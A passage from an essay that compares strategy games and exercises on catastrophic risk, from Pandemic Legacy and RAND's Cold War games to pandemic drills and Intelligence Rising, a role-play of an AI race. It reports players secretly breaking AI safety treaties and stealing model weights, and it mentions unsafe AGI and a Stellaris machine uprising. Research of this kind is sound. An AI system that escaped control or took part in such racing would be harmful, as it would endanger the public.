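Matt Leacock and Rob Daviau designed Pandemic Legacy: Season 1 as a campaign set over twelve months, with changes to the board that carry over from one session to the next. The players are disease experts who travel between cities, treat the sick, build research stations and look for cures. They lose if outbreaks get out of hand or time runs out. A player's essay in PopMatters describes how one disease becomes incurable and turns its victims into zombie-like "Fallen". Panic rises, cities riot and research stations become harder to place. The players then unlock military bases,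 which rioters cannot destroy, and military characters who can travel quickly between them. Only the soldier, one of these characters, can remove the Fallen from the board.

The rules don't require players to use any of this, but it makes the game easier, and the essayist's group built bases in every region. They later found a dossier revealing that conspirators had manufactured the disease to seize the cities and impose martial law. The soldier had been killing civilians who needed help. The group then had to dismantle the military network it had built. The essayist blamed himself more than the soldier, because he had made each choice that led there.

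This is close to what Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism, and the players themselves set it in motion. The designers wrote the conspiracy in advance, which lets them make the point forcefully. But every group that gets far enough discovers it, however carefully the group has supervised the army, so the betrayal is no better evidence about emergency powers than the mod's counter is about AI. The players' choice to rely on the bases is more informative, because nobody forced it. The story may also be too hopeful in one respect, since the players get a chance to dismantle the apparatus, which the subjects of a stable tyranny would not have.

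Daybreak, which Leacock designed with Matteo Menapace, is about climate change. WBUR's *'Daybreak' board game tasks players to collaborate to stave off climate change* (2024) describes the roles as the United States, Europe, China and a "Majority World" of countries that have contributed least to emissions and will suffer most. Players spend cards on measures such as clean energy and forests. Each round, they add carbon cubes to the board and face a set of crises. They win at "drawdown", when the world absorbs at least as much carbon as it emits, and lose if the climate collapses first. The designers consulted environmental groups, and each card has a code that links to an explanation by climate experts and often to suggestions for action.

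Menapace told WBUR that Daybreak was meant to show a complex problem that people can solve only by working together. The rules make this true by ensuring that no government gains from leaving the work to others. A player running the United States may hesitate to give up a useful card, but has no individual score to protect. Jacobin's *All Games Are Political* praises the game, which won a leading German board game prize, for modelling blocs that cooperate. Daybreak is a useful model of what cooperation could achieve, but it teaches little about how hard it is to get cooperation started.

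In the session that WBUR describes, the worst crisis was a card called "Fossil Fuel Subsidies", and the American player had to set aside solar research to deal with it. Governments choose to subsidise fossil fuels, usually because companies and voters want them to, but the game treats the subsidies as an outside event, like a storm. Nobody plays an oil company that would lose from the transition or a driver who objects to the price of petrol, so the players never have to decide how far to override them.

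### Surveillance as the decision

In Orwell, a computer game by Osmotic Studios, the player is a newly recruited operator of a state surveillance system that opens people's public pages and private messages. The operator is investigating a bombing in Freedom Plaza, and their main resource is information. Passing a fact to a government handler moves the investigation forward, while withholding it protects someone's privacy. The first suspect is Cassandra Watergate, whom a court once acquitted of hitting a policeman with a brick. The operator can choose whether to tell the handler that she has her boyfriend's credit card without his knowledge. Some other facts must be passed on before the story can continue, so the operator cannot withhold everything and keep playing.

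In VICE's *'Orwell' Is a Game About Surveillance That Misses The Details*, Cameron Kunzelman reviewed the opening chapter of *Orwell*, which the studio released as a demo. He thought it presented the conflict between privacy and safety without what makes it difficult. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators on Reddit accused two innocent men, and commentators speculated freely about the bombers' origins. In the chapter, the data are perfect, the newspapers make no such mistakes, and prejudice plays no part in whom the system watches.

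A surveillance game that leaves out errors changes the trade-off between freedom and safety. In a country of ten million people, ten of whom are planning an attack, a system that catches all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false suspects. A person it flags would have roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of being guilty. A player who sees only accurate files will think that safety requires only a loss of privacy. If the designer added false matches, the player would also have to deal with wrongful arrests, and perhaps with missed attackers, because officers would be busy with the wrong people. The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's Panopticon, where officers must decide which of the software's warnings deserve a visit.

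In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI or Nay-I?*, a single player becomes Minister of Technology in the fictional nation of Genovia, learns how two applications of AI work, Face ID and public surveillance, and decides whether to allow them. The university wants to demystify AI and help the public form better-informed views. The minister can refuse a system before it exists, which is a more useful power than the player has in *Orwell*, where an operator who sympathises with Cassandra can only hide a few facts from a system that is already running. However, the minister decides at a distance from the people under surveillance and has no colleague with a different view. A class could add one by having students play in pairs and agree on each decision.

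### Who shapes a technology

In Civilization V, the technology tree fixes what people can invent, and players choose only the order and speed. Some commenters in the MetaFilter discussion thought this made the game poorly suited to CSER's message, because it presents history as a single path that every society must follow. Tethics, a board game from an EU-funded education project, starts from the opposite assumption. Its designers drew on the critical theory of technology developed by Andrew Feenberg, who argues that no technology is neutral, because each design contains the values of the groups that had a say in it, and that wider participation leads to technology that serves more people.

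The players represent the State, the Market, Research and the Public. A round begins with a technology, such as deep brain stimulation or testing in a pandemic, and usually four of its ethical or social aspects. Each group holds cards that show how much it cares about each aspect, and secretly adds as many influence tokens as it likes. The highest total wins the aspect. Someone reads out what follows from that group's victory, and then what would have happened if each of the others had won. The game has 96 of these outcome texts, one for each of the four groups on each of 24 technologies. It presents technologies against a background of existential risks, but a round ends with one group shaping the design, without a disaster that makes everybody lose.

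This comes closer than the Civilization mod to the ordinary politics of technology, because players compete for control over a design. Hearing all four outcomes also makes it hard to believe that the winning design was the only possible one. But the auction fits awkwardly with Feenberg's theory. He wants more groups to take part in each design, while the rules let one group dominate each aspect, and none of the 96 texts describes a compromise. Players also explain their positions after the cards and tokens have decided the result, so a good argument cannot change it. The designers chose dominance because it is easier to teach, and they leave shared influence to the discussion. A group that skipped the discussion could reasonably conclude that technology belongs to whoever spends the most influence.

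In To Tech or Not to Tech, teams representing countries face the question of who decides on geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Pablo Suarez of the Red Cross and Red Crescent designed the game to start a conversation about the subject. *How a game prompted 'the big talk' about geoengineering governance* (Jones, 2018) describes a session with 45 business students, most of whom had never heard of geoengineering. Teams representing five countries prepared for floods and droughts while the odds became increasingly hard to judge. Jones doesn't reveal the later twists, to avoid spoiling them, but reports that the students ended up arguing about who should decide, under what conditions and whose voice matters, whereas a debate he had tried with the previous year's class had been dull.

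Geoengineering is a good subject for this treatment because a measure that protects one country could cause drought in another. If a government acts alone, other countries have no say in the decision, but if the rules require general consent, any country can block a measure that would protect the rest. Suarez's use of national teams shows this conflict but hides the one within each country, where farmers and city-dwellers may want different weather.

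### Choosing the danger before the policy

*AI Governance Strategy Builder* offers the widest choice of policies, with 41 options that range from laissez-faire to a global moratorium and include whistleblower protections, licences, limits on computing power and kill switches. The player is a global leader in charge of AI, with a budget that includes political capital as well as money. The player first picks a worldview named after a well-known figure in the debate. In the world of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, the creator's demonstration package of policies had a zero per cent chance of success. A player who expects things to work out can choose the world of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of that view, and try laissez-faire.

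The Civilization mod lacks this setting. Like the adjustable danger in the worked race game, this setting lets a doubter and a believer test the same package in both worlds. The program runs each package many times with different random outcomes, so the player sees a probability, which is harder to mistake for a prophecy than a single ending.

The game's main weakness is the numbers that connect policies to survival, such as how much a licensing scheme helps in each world. Like the cost of inspections in the race game, these are assumptions that players cannot test by playing. The creator had an AI coding tool produce the first version in ten minutes, then spent a few hours polishing and debugging it, and says the game doesn't really capture the challenges that make AI governance hard. One of those challenges is getting other governments to agree, but players can select an international agency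 from a list and no rival president can reject it. A commenter also noticed that the choice of budget works as a second difficulty setting. Choosing a large budget of political capital assumes away much of the opposition before the game begins.

The table compares the nine games by what their rules or published descriptions put in front of the player.

| Game | Is liberty scored? | Is the risk visible? | Can restraint win? | Who is missing from the table? |
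|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence mod | No | Yes, as a counter that ends at 800 | Yes, by another kind of victory, if rivals' labs stay below the limit | AI companies, scientists, citizens |
| Balance of Power | No, only prestige | Partly; the rival's resolve is hidden | Yes, though backing down costs prestige | People in the smaller countries |
| Pandemic Legacy | No, but martial law drives the plot | Disease and panic are; the conspiracy is not | Players may do without the bases, at the price of a harder game | Residents of the cities |
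| Daybreak | No | Yes, as carbon and crises | Yes, cutting emissions is the way to win | Voters, fossil fuel companies |
| Orwell | No, but privacy is what the player gives up | Partly, through suspects' files | Only in part; some facts must go to the handler | Biased or mistaken investigators |
| AI or Nay-I? | Liberty is the subject of the decision | Through written dilemmas | The minister can refuse a technology | Other decision-makers |
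| Tethics | No, players argue about it | Through written scenarios | A group can bid low, but another then decides | Rival countries |
| To Tech or Not to Tech | No, teams debate who may decide | Partly, as weather with uncertain odds | Left to the debate | Groups within each country |
| AI Governance Strategy Builder | No, the result is about survival | Yes, as a probability after the player has chosen | Depends on the worldview | Governments that refuse to cooperate |

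### Does putting the player in command favour central control?

None of the nine games scores liberty separately, and most make the player a ruler or minister. Critics of Civilization have long seen this as a political message. One MetaFilter commenter describes the player as an unageing god-king, the only real character in the civilisation. *Cultural Success in Civ V* points out that a player can build a society on "liberty" while keeping total control of it. In such a game, the ruler selects freedom as a bonus, and the people cannot use it to disobey.

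The mod inherits this arrangement, so only its states are beyond control, whereas in Bostrom's semi-anarchic world neither states nor individuals are under reliable control. The mod's civilisations compete, break treaties and go to war, but every laboratory inside them does as the ruler commands. Domestic control works perfectly without reducing anyone's liberty, so players have no reason to ask whether they would want it.

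The mod's treatment of world government is even stranger. It replaces only the scientific victory, so a player can still win Civilization V by capturing every rival's original capital. Conquest removes the competitors who might build unsafe AI, and it counts as a win. Caplan and Bostrom would both ask whether anyone could ever remove the conqueror from power. If the rules counted permanent tyranny as a shared loss, some conquerors would lose along with everyone else.

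The charge fits the other games less well. Pandemic Legacy uses the convenience of central control as a trap. In Orwell, the player is near the bottom of the hierarchy, reads a suspect's messages, and sees how an order to collect information affects the person being watched. Tethics has no ruler, and the State is one of four bidders. Even in AI Governance Strategy Builder, where the player is in charge, the player can choose to control very little. In Stellaris, a computer game about galactic empires, too much control can be dangerous. Another MetaFilter commenter recalls that an empire that relies heavily on intelligent machines and denies them citizenship may provoke an uprising, and that the machines may later spare empires that treated their own machines well.

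Giving one player command is also practical, because someone has to make the decisions and a game in which committees blocked every proposal would be realistic but tedious. It becomes misleading when everyone obeys automatically, because players then compare a safety measure that works perfectly with a danger that is certain to grow. A designer could correct this with simple rules that let laboratories evade inspection or citizens vote the player out.

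A single-player game still has no other person who can object. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) concedes that video games give the audience an active role but hardly satisfy the call for the public to help imagine a technology's future. Avin concluded that experts and the public have to explore that future together, and that role-play was one way to do it. That conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, in which another person plays the rival president and can refuse.

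## Nuclear and pandemic exercises: what the historical record shows

Officials and academics were playing the roles of rival leaders in games decades before Intelligence Rising. To show that such a game changed a powerful person's mind, a historian would need to know what that person thought before and after it, and what else happened in between. The surviving records seldom contain all of this. They are mostly scenarios, lists of players, official reports and stories that participants told years later.

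### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s RAND had two competing games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the first, which RAND's mathematicians built, from the archives. Over two weeks, the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could see one another's boards. The rules fixed the damage from a hydrogen bomb. In an opening strike, the target lost half its capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its armed forces. One round began with the United States and the Soviet Union bombing each other, after which a third player, representing the Middle East, occupied them both. The final round ended in atomic war.

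RAND's social scientists thought this design ridiculous and wrote their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior US diplomats joined the last run, which took up nearly all the players' time for a month. Area specialists played the governments they studied and could try anything the referees found plausible. They made their moves in secret, and the referees could leak a move to the other side or give that side false information. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines, riots and the deaths of leaders. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four runs.

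In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), two of the designers, valued the method for education, for trying out strategies in advance, and for finding research questions. They thought one of its greatest benefits was new insight into "the pressure, the uncertainties, and the moral and intellectual difficulties" of making foreign policy. Their colleague W. P. Davison observed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to choose, and that players tended to judge real decisions differently afterwards. When Davison took the game to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat played the United States and then admitted sympathising for the first time with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

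Emery argues that realism made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions, while abstraction let the mathematicians' players drop bombs casually. This is plausible, but the two games also differed in their players, length, secrecy and rules, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Davison's remark is the nearest thing in the RAND record to evidence of changed views, but he ran these games and had not surveyed the players. The change he describes may not be an improvement, because a player who discovers how hard a secretary of state's job is may become more forgiving of bad policies as well as good ones.

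### Crisis games for officials

The economist Thomas Schelling brought political games to people who were handling a real crisis. Planners disguised one game as a conference on NATO's long-range planning. According to the Hoover Institution's archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, it ran from 8 to 11 September, a month after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. Two teams of about four people from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House made four moves each, and a control team decided the results.

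A participant in the games of this period told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that it was surprisingly hard to get a nuclear war started. The control team fed the players false information to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked. One early game was meant to study what would happen at the headquarters of the US bomber force, but little happened there because the fighting seldom came close to nuclear use.

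The participant remembered two practical lessons. The first was that speed often mattered more than numbers, because a platoon available within a day could do what would later take a company. The second came from a game in which American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that fixed in advance what the allies would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure had only replaced the argument about what to do next with an argument about which stage they were in. A treaty that requires states to shut down a technology once it crosses a danger threshold could have the same problem.

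The participant thought the players were cautious because the kind of people who reach high office would not be reckless even in a game. If so, the players were already restrained before the game, and it taught them little about restraint. Reid Pauly's study of 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, which Emery summarises, supports this reading. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games, and elite players were more reluctant than others. They seldom gave moral reasons, and talked more about deterrence, practicality and reputation.

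The games affected people emotionally. Of 77 participants in the MIT games who reported on their involvement, 65 per cent called it "extreme" or "intense". Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games there, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream, and said the emotion took time to wear off. This is good evidence that the experience was strong, but the emotion may have faded without any lasting effect on participants' opinions.

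The Sigma games on Vietnam are the clearest evidence that powerful players don't always act on what a game shows them. The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the games in the 1960s, and the players included President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Earle Wheeler. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) calls the games a "chillingly accurate forecast" of where the war might lead. The United States still sent combat troops in 1965. Some players may have had doubts after the games, but they also had to consider an ally in danger, the president's reputation and the next election.

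### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet is the best-known case of a game that supposedly changed nuclear policy. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, describes it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026). Schelling suggested the game to Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, in November 1981 as a way to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Schelling led the umpires, and several hundred people from the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department took part. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions, while two stand-ins played their parts in front of everyone else. Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew he and Vessey were involved, or that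 the Soviets would find out.

The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied armies then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When the armies started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, and later strategic weapons that were aimed at military bases but also hit cities. Both explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. With western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger followed NATO doctrine to its last stage and ordered a general nuclear strike, and about half a billion people died in the simulated war.

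Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote that Weinberger and Vessey then rejected many strategic ideas as irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, including using nuclear weapons early and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They also stopped assuming that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike.

The declassified evidence for this is thin. The Defense Department has released the after-action report with heavy deletions, and the remaining text doesn't give the findings or their implications for policy. War Room quotes one sentence from it, a warning that signals one side thinks are clear are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game", which supports the claim that players misread each other. Bracken is the source for what Weinberger concluded. The details of the escalation come from a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create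 the game and stood in for Weinberger, and from a 2024 article by the journalist William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber were well placed to know what happened, but they were describing the importance of their own work, decades later in Karber's case.

Bracken explains why an official report might miss what people learned. In *Game Changer*, the first chapter of his book on nuclear strategy, he writes that the best insights often come in side conversations over coffee, and that participants tone them down in the write-up when they go back to defending their departments. He also describes officials who refuse to play out a scenario in which Iran has the bomb, because they suspect that holding the game is a first step towards accepting an Iranian bomb. If he is right, a game can affect policy by making it possible to discuss a subject, even if it changes nobody's opinion. But if write-ups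 tone down the best insights, his claim about Weinberger is harder to check, because the most important evidence would be the least likely to reach an archive.

Other events in 1983 could also have made officials more wary of nuclear war. A secret history by the National Security Agency, quoted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013), called 1982 to 1984 the most dangerous period of US-Soviet confrontation since the Cuban missile crisis. In autumn 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and a CIA estimate reported that Soviet air units in Germany and Poland went on high alert. President Reagan also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Until 1991, NATO formally kept the doctrine that the American team had followed to disaster.

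It is also unclear how much anyone should have learned from the escalation. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) calls the war's quick escalation unsurprising, because nuclear weapons leave little room for subtle strategy. Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them. When the Soviet team refused to stop after a limited strike, Weinberger learned what some of his own government's analysts believed about Moscow. Those analysts may have been right, but the Americans who played the Soviets in the early 1960s had been much more restrained.

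Proud Prophet probably affected Weinberger, because Bracken's account is specific and a secretary who orders a nuclear strike himself in a game has reason to think about it. A case like this can show that a game can change the views of someone in power, but not how often that happens, because people write books about the games that seemed to matter and forget the rest. We also can't tell how long any change lasted without a record of what Weinberger believed before June 1983 and in the years that followed.

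### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Pandemic exercises are a harder test, because a real pandemic soon followed several of them. They also make the trade-off between freedom and safety more immediate than nuclear games do, because the players' own citizens lose freedom.

In Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, former officials and others played the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The first cases appeared in Oklahoma City. Within two weeks of game time, 16,000 people in 25 states were ill, 1,000 were dead and the country's 12 million doses of vaccine were nearly gone. The players had to decide who should get the vaccine, whether to restrict travel, and whether soldiers should enforce quarantine. The organisers, led by a biodefence centre at Johns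 Hopkins University, concluded that the country needed more vaccine, more hospital capacity and a clearer division of authority between the federal government and the states. They also warned that forcible restrictions could fail without the public's trust.

The pressure on the players depended on an assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. Epidemiologists disputed this, and some estimates from past outbreaks were less than half as high. Over two rounds of infection, the number of new cases grows 100-fold if each person infects ten others, but only 16-fold if each infects four. At the lower rate, isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts looks far more promising.

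By the end of 2001 the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Randall Larsen, one of the designers of Dark Winter, recalled briefing Vice President Dick Cheney about the exercise soon after the attacks of 11 September. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise, and in the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists, killing five people. Dark Winter may have helped to direct a frightened administration towards smallpox in particular, though it would be hard to argue that the exercise caused the fear.

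Clade X, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in Washington in May 2018, comes closest of these exercises to simulating an existential risk. In its scenario, a group that wanted to shrink the human population released an engineered virus, and 150 million people died within twenty months. Former officials and politicians playing the president's advisers argued over travel bans, the quarantine of people who might be infected, and who should receive the first vaccine. The organisers' recommendations included the ability to make new vaccines in months instead of years, a stronger public health system, and international oversight of research that could make pandemics more likely.

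The White House published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018, but Congress had demanded one before Clade X. In 2020 companies did produce COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, but they relied on decades of research and enormous public spending during the emergency, so their success is weak evidence that a one-day exercise had any influence. The other recommendations fared worse, and many American health departments were short of staff and money when COVID-19 arrived.

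The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019 to test the officials who would have to respond to a pandemic. Other federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to ask for equipment, and cities made conflicting decisions about closing schools. American manufacturers could not have supplied enough masks and other protective equipment. In March 2020, The New York Times published details from a draft report on the exercise dated October 2019.

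By then much of this was happening. Hospitals were running out of masks, states were bidding against each other for supplies, and that same month the government moved the lead for its operations from the health department to the emergency management agency. Officials had identified the right problems but had not fixed them. A few months was too little time to build mask factories but enough to settle who was in charge. President Trump had signed an order in September 2019 to speed up flu vaccine production, but that policy had separate origins and did nothing about masks. Some participants may have responded better because they had rehearsed, though nobody can observe how they would have done otherwise. Still, Crimson Contagion shows that knowing about a weakness doesn't guarantee the money, authority or time to repair it.

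The Johns Hopkins center, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201 in front of cameras in New York on 18 October 2019. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health played an emergency board. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to people in Brazil, and killed 65 million people in eighteen months. The board discussed how to share scarce medical supplies, whether to restrict travel and trade, and what governments and technology companies should do about false information, which raised the question of who should have the authority to censor others. The organisers recommended that countries keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, but within months most governments had restricted travel.

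COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan about two months after Event 201, and people online claimed that the organisers had predicted or even planned the pandemic. In January 2020 the center explained that its scenario was not a forecast and used a different, fictional virus. Coronaviruses were an obvious choice, since they had caused outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. The claims spread anyway, and a conspiracy film released in August 2020 made the exercise a central part of its story.

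Public exercises have this drawback because they leave behind recordings of influential people calmly discussing mass death and censorship, which anyone can edit to look like a plan. This harms the health experts whom the public most needs to trust in an emergency. One of the event's own recommendations had been to prepare for false information. Organisers could avoid the problem by playing in private, as Weinberger did, but then outsiders would have to rely on selective reports and ageing participants' memories to learn what happened.

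### An experiment on the players' weapons

Most of these exercises ran once or a few times, with a different scenario each time. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues) points out that war games have often been one-offs that may not collect data rigorously. The paper's online game, SIGNAL, can be repeated hundreds of times under the same rules, with a computer instead of an umpire.

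Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used the game SIGNAL to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Three players run imaginary countries on a map of hexagons for up to five rounds, scoring points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In each round they place tokens and face-down cards to signal what they might do, and they can bluff before deciding which cards to play. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons and Orange doesn't. In 209 games, the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In another 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon, and a weapon that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The 1,275 players came from a Berkeley laboratory, an online marketplace for small paid tasks and other convenient sources.

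The smaller weapons made no statistically significant difference. Reddie and Goldblum's estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games, whether or not the smaller ones were available. The margin of error is too wide to rule out an effect, since the true rate with the smaller weapons could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 81 per cent. Players also knew which round was the last, when nobody could retaliate. Without that round, the rates were 61 per cent with only large weapons and 66 per cent with both kinds, still not a significant difference.

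In a separate survey, 208 people read about similar crises and recommended responses. About 33 per cent of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64 per cent of those who also had the smaller ones. The difference was significant, but the second group had more nuclear options and could tick as many as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. The same weapons can therefore seem more tempting in a survey than in a game against opponents who can retaliate.

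SIGNAL's players used nuclear weapons far more readily than the officials and strategists in Pauly's study, who used them in two of 26 games. SIGNAL's coloured hexagons may make destruction feel as abstract as the percentages in the RAND mathematicians' game did, and people playing for points have no career or reputation to protect. The two groups of players also differed, although SIGNAL players who had worked in national security were about as likely as the others to end up in a game that went nuclear. Few of them are likely to have been as senior as a cabinet secretary, so SIGNAL's results don't show whether the format or the players made the difference.

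SIGNAL's design also can't show whether a game changes anyone's views. The researchers recorded whether a player used a nuclear card, and asked about age, politics and experience before play, but they did not compare players' opinions about nuclear weapons before and after. A player who never fired a nuclear weapon may have run short of resources. The two groups had different arsenals, but there was no group that didn't play, so if the game had left every player horrified by nuclear weapons, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

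## Intelligence Rising: the record of 43 games about an AI race

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-play about an AI race that Avin helped to create. Like SIGNAL, the game ran many times under much the same rules. But a person decides most of the results, and the record consists largely of what three facilitators remember.

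### From a three-person role-play to a charity

In July 2017 Avin tried out a role-play about the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It "did not end well", according to CSER. Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten was meant to be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely in reality.

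In one of these sessions, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, but a universal basic income kept most people content. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had also developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most kinds of intellectual work. Estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

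Free-form sessions like this were hard to compare because the roles and possible actions kept changing. In late summer 2019, a larger group turned the role-play into a tabletop game with fixed teams and a technology tree during a five-day workshop at the Oxford institute. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The pandemic then forced the designers online, where they began testing a new version in April. This version gave each team its own victory conditions, added shared loss conditions and introduced "concerns", harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce.

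In-person play resumed in 2022, the same year the team set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to run the game. In 2023 the designers added a tree of policies for governing AI, but their study excludes the games that used it.

### How a turn works

In the games the study covers, two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Every team has a budget and scores for soft power (its influence), hard power (its military strength) and cyber power. The teams negotiate first, then each commits to two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, tells teams privately how their secret moves turned out, and narrates the public events.

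In a hypothetical turn pieced together from examples in the 2025 paper, the US government spends the negotiation trying to persuade Alphabet to agree on a joint strategy. It then offers more visas to AI researchers and asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons. Alphabet publicly supports joint safety research but secretly assigns most of its researchers to a more powerful system. Tencent recruits staff through its popular video games while the Chinese government launches a secret cyber operation to copy Alphabet's work. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power and rolls dice to decide whether the theft succeeds. If it does, Alphabet may not find out until Tencent suddenly catches up.

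The technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be an AGI that pursues its own goals or a comprehensive set of AI services. A measure of global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and has often fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A US presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator settles it with a die roll adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

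When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator normally asks whether it would rather wait. Each team that deploys rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is then 64 per cent if two teams deploy and 51 per cent if three do. The game therefore resembles the worked race in which every company's shortcuts threaten the world, rather than the Oxford model, in which only the winner's shortcuts do.

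Even a group with a strong treaty that nobody has broken usually has to roll dice to decide whether humanity survives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find this unacceptable, but they put the roll in the game themselves. The facilitators also varied in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, so two equally careful groups could have faced different odds.

### What three facilitators remembered

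Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form that recounted the main events and rated the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. They completed the form for 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client.

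Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The facilitators then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what patterns recurred in play, and how their own views had changed. Finally, Saeri led a session in which they grouped and discussed the answers.

Writing the lists separately reduced the chance that one person's memory would dominate. But for the 26 games without a form, the facilitators had only their memories and some of the client reports, and the oldest games had taken place almost four years earlier. The paper usually gives frequencies in phrases such as "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether something happened in eight games or in twenty. The three had also exchanged lessons throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers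 would be. The form may have shaped what they noticed, since someone who has to rate espionage after every game will probably look out for it.

The players were unusual too. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and at least 39 games included some such players. The organisers tell players in their briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, that they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists every game by type of client. Nineteen games were for university courses, student groups or other training courses, four were for AI companies, and none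 was for a client identified as a government, although three clients are listed only as "other".

### Secret research and slow governments

Theft between players was among the most common events in the games. They stole secret methods and the weights of trained AI models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Teams also secretly used underhand tactics that they condemned in public. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until the safety research is complete, then secretly carries on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that building up cyber power destabilised the games more than building up armies did, perhaps because a team can do it unseen.

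The companies almost always raced even when all the research was public, as one might expect from the Oxford model, in which a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety. Confidential audits might work better than either secrecy or publication, because an inspector can check a laboratory's safety without giving its methods to competitors. Players rarely made audits a priority, perhaps because they thought companies would never accept the intrusion, or because they ran out of actions. The facilitators don't say which.

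Governments usually fell behind companies. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate large parts of the economy or build radically transformative AI. Groups that took strong action on safety early sometimes lost interest in later turns. The facilitators take this as a warning that real governments could become complacent after a first round of regulation.

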